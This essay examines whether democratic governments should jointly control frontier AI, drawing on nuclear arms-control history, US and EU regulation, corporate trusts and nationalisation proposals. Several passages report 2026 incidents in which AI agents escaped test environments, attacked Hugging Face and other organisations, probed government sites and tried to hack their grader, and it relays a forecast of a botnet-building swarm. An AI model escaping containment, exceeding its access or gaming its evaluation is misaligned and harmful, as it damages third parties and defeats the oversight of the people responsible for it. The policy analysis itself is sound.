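# Joint democratic control of powerful AI, and the lessons of Cold War nuclear arms control

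## What would joint democratic control of powerful AI mean?

Joint democratic control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that several democratic governments together hold binding power over the most capable AI systems, by owning them, licensing them or setting limits on them. Today private companies build those systems and largely decide for themselves what to build and when to sell it. People who want governments to take over some of that power often cite nuclear weapons, which states have owned from the start and which the United States and the Soviet Union later limited by treaty. The comparison can mislead because the Cold War treaties were agreements between rivals to limit each other, which is different from allies sharing control of a technology.

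### How a company makes and releases a frontier system

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One of them, as of December 2026, is Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic. Engineers train such a system by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data, repeatedly adjusting a vast set of numbers, called model weights, until the system answers well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the system, so companies guard the weights closely. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and few organisations can afford it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and those of its main competitor, OpenAI, at $750 billion.

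Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Nobody outside the company can download the weights. Customers send requests over the internet and pay by the amount of text. Anthropic also released the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. To use Mythos 5.2, an organisation generally has to pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes, and Anthropic both sets the criteria and decides who meets them.

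At the end of 2026, the frontier consists of three or four American companies, with Chinese firms behind them overall but closer on some specialised rankings. On Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the top ten places in late November, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth in Arena's ranking for building web interfaces. Arena measures what users like rather than what a model can do, and other tests rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

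Much of the argument about public control concerns systems more capable than these. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed the best people in nearly every field. In US government documents, however, "super intelligence" may refer to an ordinary chatbot. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Görgen noted in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines AI.

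### Who decides today

In the United States, a company can decide to start a very large training run without a federal licence. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith (2026) observed in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The federal government has a voluntary arrangement for examining AI models before release. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, under which a group led by the National Security Agency was to draw up a framework for developers to let the government examine their models for up to thirty days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The administration then kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller developers, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public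 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its publication, arguing that a government that reviews frontier models must itself be open to public oversight.

The US government has one binding legal power over training, which it uses abroad. Through export controls, the Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and so how much compute they can assemble. By May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Export controls do not cover chips that American companies install in the United States.

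The newest federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- controls during training and deployment, which watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and keep models from hacking;
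- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's own board, which receives the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as lacking any formal enforcement mechanism. Görgen pointed out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The text leaves legislation for later. On 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, but the Accord doesn't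 penalize them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is separately investigating several AI companies and might take an interest in a firm that advertised an audit and skipped it, though any penalty would be for misleading people rather than for unsafe training.

The European Union has gone further. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies with very capable models must have outside experts test them, and must also monitor them once they are on the market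 and report serious incidents.

These powers were soon tested for the first time, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and sent more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Several outlets wrote of an investigation, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings, though possibly not before January.

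The Act may not apply early enough to govern a training run. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches, and some hold that it covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If that holds up in court, the Commission can punish an escape and keep a product out of Europe, but it cannot order a laboratory in California to stop training. The threat of losing European customers may still change what the laboratory does.

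American states have filled part of the gap at home. Crowell & Moring reported that recent state laws require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits, and that California added a process for validating AI auditors in October. A failed Utah bill illustrates this type of legislation. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 total operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The White House told the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

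The administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive order and by a proposed agency statement, but neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not signed on, but Democrats won both chambers in November and take them over in January, so her version has a real chance in the House. OpenAI's own plan for building federal law out of the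 state laws, which Khan (2026) recounted in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is titled "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", but the title refers to democracy within a single country.

### Degrees of public control

All of these arrangements give the public some say over AI, but they differ in who could stop a training run already under way.

Under **voluntary promises**, only the company can make itself stop. The Accord's board committee might press the managers to stop, but the committee's members are the company's own directors.

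**Audits and licences** give public officials different powers. An auditor can report that a training run is dangerous but cannot stop it. A licensing authority can refuse permission, but a licence for release does not restrict training. Most American proposals go little further than this. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), a survey of these proposals, describes a House plan for government-assigned testers to check models before release or broad internal use, and a proposal in an expert report for California's governor to let the state order a dangerous model shut down. Both would act on a model that already exists. A proposal by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would apply earlier, by banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. A public official could halt an ordinary large training run only if the licence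 covered training itself, for instance every run above 10^26 operations.

How much control a **public shareholding** gives depends on the terms of the shares. In 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits but no power to slow the company down. The same year, the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries a veto over listed decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over large training runs.

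**Full public ownership** gives the decision to whoever the government appoints. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a board approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in research, and that the project prepare for theft of the weights and for "internal power grabs". The last precaution matters because someone still has to oversee the people who control the off switch, even under public ownership.

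**Treaty limits** can forbid a training run, but they usually give no foreign official the power to end one. Each government has to stop its own companies, and the others can inspect, protest or withdraw. A government can keep such a commitment only if it has power over its companies, so a treaty on training also needs one of the other forms of control.

### One government, allies or rivals

Any of these degrees of control can involve one government, several friendly governments or adversaries. The table gives an example of each combination where one exists, using nuclear history and other industries when there is no example from AI.

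| | One government | Allied democracies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | White House Accord, 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration on AI supply chains | Agreement between Trump and Xi that AI needs safety measures, 2026 |
| Audits and licences | Illinois's safety audits | EU AI Act | Inspections of civilian nuclear plants under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Public shareholding | US stake in Intel, 2025 | Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and German utilities own | No clear case |
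| Full public ownership | A national AGI project (proposal) | CERN, the European physics laboratory | The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy (failed) |
| Treaty limits | Impossible alone | West Germany's 1954 pledge to its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its soil | The 1972 US–Soviet limits on missiles |

Allied democracies have little joint control over AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* and the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* express shared aims about chips, minerals, energy and trusted partners, but neither gives its signatories joint power over a model. The EU AI Act comes closest to joint democratic control, since 27 democracies have given one body powers that bind companies. But the leading companies are all outside the EU, and the Act governs a market more than it governs training. Rivals have even less joint control. Trump and Xi agreed that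 safety measures are needed, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, but that is far from agreeing on specific measures.

Allies who share control create a common authority. They can pool money and secrets, hold the model weights jointly, outvote a member and send disputes to a court that all of them accept. The 1972 US-Soviet agreements only set limits. Washington gained no vote over Soviet missiles, and each side kept its own factories, warheads and chain of command. Each relied on being able to see whether the other was keeping to the limits. Such agreements depend on verification, the methods parties use to check on each other, and on the response window, the time a party has to act once it discovers a breakout (a secret or open dash past the limits). Allies worry about cheating too, but they have many more ways to detect it and much less to fear if they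 detect it late.

The missile treaties are therefore the wrong precedent for democracies running AI together, and Urenco would be a better one. A consortium and a treaty also solve different problems. A consortium of democracies could stop a training run at Anthropic but would have no authority over one at Alibaba. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could limit both companies while leaving them privately owned.

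The treaties were also easier to carry out than an AI agreement would be, because in 1972 each government already owned every missile it was promising to limit. If an American president promised Beijing today that no American company would train a model above some size, he would have to stretch emergency powers or get a new law from Congress to keep that promise.

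## Is it legitimate for private companies to control powerful AI?

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others, not just the ability to do so. A company that trains a frontier model usually breaks no law, and most people accept that a business may take risks with its own money. Critics of private control therefore have to show that AI companies exercise power over other people, and that owning the models does not give them the right to do so.

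Private control of AI is easier to justify over users than over people who never signed up, because users can stop using the product. Even so, companies have considerable power over their users. According to *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure that runs it and changes the rules of access on its own, while users can't take months of accumulated conversations to a rival. People who never signed up don't have the option of leaving, yet some of them still had dealings with AI companies in the summer of 2026.

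In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped through an unknown software flaw. Over four days they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a second company, Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and had tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and it comes from the head of a rival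 company, though he admitted to similar, milder incidents at Anthropic.

### The case against private control

The argument from consent starts from the premise that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their permission. Companies that train frontier models impose such a risk on everyone, including people who have never used one, and they haven't asked permission, so they have no right to impose it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the principle: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room."

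Taken literally, the premise would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. It would also give each of eight billion people a veto over any training run. Driving is acceptable roughly because a legislature that answers to the pedestrians sets speed limits and requires licences and insurance. A better version of the argument is that companies need permission from a body that represents the people at risk. A defender could reply that Congress has permitted large training runs by not forbidding them. That is plausible when legislators have weighed a risk and decided to tolerate it, but less so when they have been trying for years to write a law and can't agree on one. This version of the argument supports licensing just as well as public ownership. It also leaves unclear whether permission from Congress would be enough, since Congress represents only Americans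 and people elsewhere may be at risk too.

A second argument is that a society should be able to dismiss the people who make decisions on which its safety depends. Voters can't dismiss the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI, so those directors shouldn't make such decisions alone. The best-known modern version of the underlying idea is in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which argues that a person is unfree under a master who can interfere at will, even if the master is kind and never does. If Pettit is right, Amodei's good intentions don't do much to answer the objection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay applies the same idea to AI, calling a world that depends on a few firms' models authoritarian in structure, whatever the intentions of the people in charge.

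Voters can't dismiss the people who run AI companies, but they can't dismiss judges or central bankers either. Elected politicians do appoint judges and central bankers, though, and a legislature can change a central bank's mandate. Congress could give AI companies a mandate too, so it is partly responsible for their lack of accountability to voters.

Dismissing anyone also requires knowing what they did, and the companies' record on disclosure in 2026 is poor. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic then searched its logs and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, in tests going back to April. OpenAI revealed only in late September that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. A voter who wanted to hold either company to account in May would have had no information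 to act on. The companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing facts they might have hidden, but they decided when to do so.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that control of superhuman AI by a few individuals would be "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy". In his view, democracy means that everyone has a voice, which requires decentralised power with checks and balances. Superhuman AI would give whoever controls it more power than anyone in history has had. The argument is about superhuman systems, and no director of Anthropic has that kind of power today. Its supporters would say that the rules have to be in place beforehand, because people who already hold such power can refuse new ones.

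Bengio's argument also applies to governments, which he lists with individuals and corporations among those that superhuman AI could make too powerful. He warns that licensing could make this problem worse by allowing only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems. He proposes a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Anyone who uses his premises to argue for a single national project has to explain why it would be safer for government officials to control the technology than for company executives to do so.

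The argument from competition is different because it applies even to companies with good intentions. Suppose safety requires slower progress. Any company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals that don't. So even a company that wants to slow down probably won't slow down enough, and society can't rely on its restraint.

Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies' own employees. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. As the blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,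 the signatories asked for the means to slow down later and took no position on whether to do so now, though many news reports presented the letter as a call to slow down. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

Anthropic had already responded to this pressure in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei went further than the employees and wrote that companies must slow down. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched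 that pledge. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not remove any danger from agents in a company's own test environment.

Amodei has some evidence on the other side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and competitors copy the practice to win candidates back. Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, which is a significant delay at the current pace. It did so to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely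 the model's aims match its makers' intentions. But there may be a limit to how far a company will go alone. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to improve its successors, while Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, think this kind of problem is easier to solve than it looks. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the race between the companies to a stag hunt. If every hunter stays in place, they all eat well, but if one runs after a hare, the stag escapes. A hunter leaves only because he doubts that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang deny that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player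 does best by defecting whatever the others do.

Suppose that in a stag hunt, a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth 0. A hunter should wait for the stag only if he thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all the others will too. If there are three others who decide independently, he has to be about 91% sure of each. Similarly, each additional company makes restraint harder, even if all of them want it. Good inspection can help by making companies more confident in each other, without changing what any of them wants. This assumes that each company values a shared slowdown more than a lead. A chief executive who expects a short lead to become permanent dominance is in a prisoner's dilemma instead, and restraining him will take a law with penalties.

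In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues that governments should control AI as they control other dangerous technologies. He says they don't let companies own nuclear weapons, they inspect and license civilian nuclear technology, and they make drug companies run years of trials before selling a medicine, because some risks are too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to the market. The people who build AI say it poses such risks. Daalder thinks governments should also own AI, and he has suggested that the European Union buy Anthropic.

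Daalder's argument is hard to rebut as a case for much stricter rules. It is a weaker case for public ownership, because private companies make drugs and have done much of the work in the nuclear industry. Daalder also calls AI "almost entirely unregulated", which overlooks the EU AI Act and several state laws. His key premise rests on the testimony of people who gain when others think their product is powerful. The July incidents are better evidence, though so far they show only computer crime.

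### What defenders of private control reply

AI companies already act under law. Courts can make them pay for harm, and InfoCom reports that Amodei's proposal would keep that liability even for companies that follow the new rules. Customers can leave, and shareholders can replace the board. The executive branch can also act without waiting for a statute, as a June 2026 letter shows. In it, more than thirty people from industry and universities asked the US administration to free one of Anthropic's models, citing foreign competition and the need to patch networks (Kelley 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

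This reply is good for ordinary harms. If an AI system gives negligent medical advice, the victim can sue, and the company's insurers will press it to do better. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and a court acts only afterwards. Customers and shareholders don't share the interests of the people at risk. Hugging Face's engineers suffered the July attack whether or not they were OpenAI's customers, and an investor loses little when an accident harms somebody else. Investors were also funding faster development. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while Amodei called for pacing, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. The June episode shows that officials can stop a company, but experts then had to petition them to relent.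 Pettit's worry about unchecked power applies to an administration that acts without a clear statute.

The most ambitious reply comes from the technologist Ramez Naam (2026), who argues in *Plural AI* that the greatest danger is one group controlling the technology, and that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. He thinks several companies selling access to closed models are much safer than one, and that models anyone can download make monopoly even less likely. Broad access lets people who run hospitals or power grids find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do, and researchers could use each company's AI to examine the others'. Naam groups AI with the printing press and the internet, and he likes to read out a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church must keep full control over the presses because they could spread evil as well as useful books.

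In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam puts the burden of proof on his opponents, arguing that fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments while fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. That argument has been weaker since July 2026, when agents cooperated in an attack nobody ordered. The attack is a real example of AI acting without orders, though it was far from a catastrophe.

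Naam's argument works well against the future he calls "Singleton", where a single superintelligence keeps everyone safe. It works less well against licensing or inspection, which can leave a dozen companies in business. Competition also creates the pressure that Amodei and the employees complain about. Rivals are good at exposing a competitor's high prices or bad products because customers will pay them for something better, but nobody pays a company to run fewer dangerous experiments. Still, one incident slightly supports Naam. Anthropic searched its logs because another company had just owned up, and a monopolist would not have had that prompt.

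Naam and his critics disagree mostly about a factual question, which is whether one AI system, or one group using it, can do damage that all the others can't repair. More copies make people safer if defenders with good AI can usually stop attackers with good AI, but each copy adds a danger if attack is easier than defence. One reader made the latter point by asking Naam to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term and defenders to have it later. He told his interviewers that he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

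Other defenders point to the record of states. Governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, far more than any company has. Naam's family lived under dictatorship in Egypt, and he says that people with that background tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* adds Tocqueville's warning about a mild, far-seeing state that keeps its citizens in permanent childhood. Amodei shares some of this worry. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

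The comparison is accurate but not quite fair, because states had armies and companies usually didn't. When a company had one, it behaved much as states do. The East India Company used its own troops to conquer and tax much of India in the eighteenth century. The British Parliament began to supervise it in 1773, and the Crown took over its rule in 1858. Parliament was surely right that no board of directors should govern a subcontinent. But Indians had no vote in Parliament either, and public control did not make British rule legitimate for them. A government's right to control something depends on which people it answers to, and a U.S. government takeover of Anthropic would give people in Lagos or Seoul no say.

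A last reply is that companies know more than officials and move faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. On this view, patients do well to follow their doctors, and the public might do well to leave AI safety to experts. But people also have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race, and the companies' own leaders have said that they can't stop one without help from governments. By Raz's test, this counts seriously against company control, despite the companies' expertise.

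### Trusts, foundations and public-benefit companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual corporate structures that should make them consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public cannot challenge the directors for neglecting their interests.

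Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of shares lets them choose a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. In principle, people with no financial interest in speed could replace managers who were moving too fast. However, the trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The shareholders' power matters more as outside investors arrive. Amodei was at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November ahead of Anthropic's expected share listing, according to a caption in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

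A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. After the restructuring of October 2025 it owned only about a quarter of the shares, so its control rests on this special right. An earlier version of the arrangement failed in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was gone. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas concluded from this that accountability is too important to leave to a company's own appointed board. One could also draw the narrower lesson that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive has little force if the employees can take their knowledge to Microsoft.

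These devices partly answer the argument from competition, because a trustee may accept a loss that an investor would refuse. Zvi concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. These devices don't answer the arguments from consent and removal. The people whom the July agents attacked have no more influence over the Long-Term Benefit Trust than over any other trust. That would begin to change if elected governments appointed some of the trustees.

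### Who could give permission?

Elected governments have the most obvious claim to control powerful AI, because voters can remove them, courts can overrule them, and they already license drugs and aircraft. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reported that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. "Regulation" could mean anything from a label on chatbots to a veto over training, so the figure is weak evidence of support for public ownership and no evidence of support for sharing control with allies. It also doesn't show that Americans trust the government to regulate AI. Rose cites a survey in which respondents preferred independent experts to both the federal government and industry to set the guardrails, with Democrats and independents especially wary of the federal government. He suggests that this is because Republicans control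 Washington. If so, some of the distrust may shift to the other party when the new Congress sits in January.

Landemore would rather ask citizens chosen at random, a method called sortition. Such a body can resemble the population more closely than a parliament does, and its members have no campaign to fund. She and Tang argue that evaluators whom the laboratories engage to judge by the laboratories' own thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and states.

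Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out a three-stage process. AI systems would first ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and draft a statement within months. Groups would then discuss the draft online, with AI moderators. Finally, national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. She doesn't claim the text would be legally binding. Her model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce as such but which governments face some consequences for flouting.

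Companies have tested parts of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. Meta ran online discussions on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. These trials show that large numbers of people can deliberate usefully, but they show less about giving the public power, since the companies picked the questions and could ignore the answers. A small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new "constitution" that the company published for its models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. Landemore's first stage would also run on the companies' own platforms and models, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that she and Tang demanded a month later. She concedes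 that the models' values don't neutrally represent humanity's. *The Economist* compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' views were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

Some critics object to sortition itself. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation, accuses Landemore of saving democracy by removing what makes it democratic. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that scholars of AI and democracy have focused too much on random selection and reasoned debate, and should study lasting publics and how these shape collective behaviour. An assembly that has disbanded can't punish a government for ignoring it, as a party or trade union can. The argument from removal also applies to Landemore's plan, because nobody can vote out a citizen chosen by lottery. Short terms and published reasons for decisions reduce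 that problem, but they don't give the losing side another chance at the next election.

An older case suggests how an assembly and an elected body can work together. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and some people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared an epidemic. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. A city official picked the members, so this wasn't sortition. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts that after months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under safeguards close to those that scientists had proposed themselves. The elected city council then turned this advice into law. Many biotechnology companies later came to Cambridge, so the rules at least didn't drive them away.

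The same division of work would suit AI. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* recommends assemblies for judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it, because these questions benefit from slow thought. A swarm of agents loose on the internet would need a response within hours, from somebody able to act that fast. Citizens chosen at random could advise on how much risk a training run may carry, a legislature could write the limit into law, and a regulator could enforce it. In the United States, that would largely answer the objections about consent and removal. But Indians and Germans would face the same risk under an American limit without having had any part in setting it.

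## Would control by a single government be enough?

The United States could bring most of frontier AI under public control without asking any other country, because most of the leading companies are American. One government can also decide faster than several. The American proposals of 2026 range from a small public shareholding to nationalisation, but few would let an official stop a training run.

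### Shares, nationalisation and a kill switch

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI industry. His office explained in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets the threshold at $200 million a year in AI-related sales, so the tax would also fall on firms that run data centres or make advanced robots. A seven-member commission would hold and vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list drawn up by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party.

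With half of the votes, the commission could defeat any proposal that needs a majority of shareholders, such as a merger, and would have great influence over who sits on the board. But shareholders rarely vote on what a company trains. Directors and managers decide that, so a commission that wanted to stop a training run would have to replace the directors or threaten to, which could take months. Sanders could fix this by adding a veto over large training runs, like the one the government holds over some decisions at U.S. Steel.

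The fund's annual payments to the public would also weaken its control. It would have to pay out 5% of its value each year, which Sanders estimates at $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. A company that loses money pays no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade. The commissioners would also know that slowing a company down would probably lower its share price, and therefore everyone's payment.

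According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over in January, but Trump could still veto it. He likes the general idea of public stakes in AI companies, unlike his former AI adviser David Sacks, who called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller government stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, in the hope that other laboratories would do the same. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining in. With 5% of the votes, the government could not block anything. The stake might even make officials more lenient. The White House was then deciding whether to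 limit the release of an OpenAI model, and Axios pointed out that the stake would give officials a financial interest in that decision.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, goes furthest. They observe that people who distrusted Google and Meta founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that market incentives then changed these companies too. They think public ownership could align the models with democratic values, and point to America's record of fostering space and telecommunications technology. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November share sale, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on a rejection. A company with public shareholders is probably under more pressure to grow.

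Nationalisation would let the US government decide what to train, who may use it and when to stop. It would not make researchers stay, and it would give the government no power over foreign developers such as Alibaba. The president would probably also need Congress to authorise it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for any property it takes. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible way around these limits: the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to a government project that companies couldn't train frontier models, even though they stayed private. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work.

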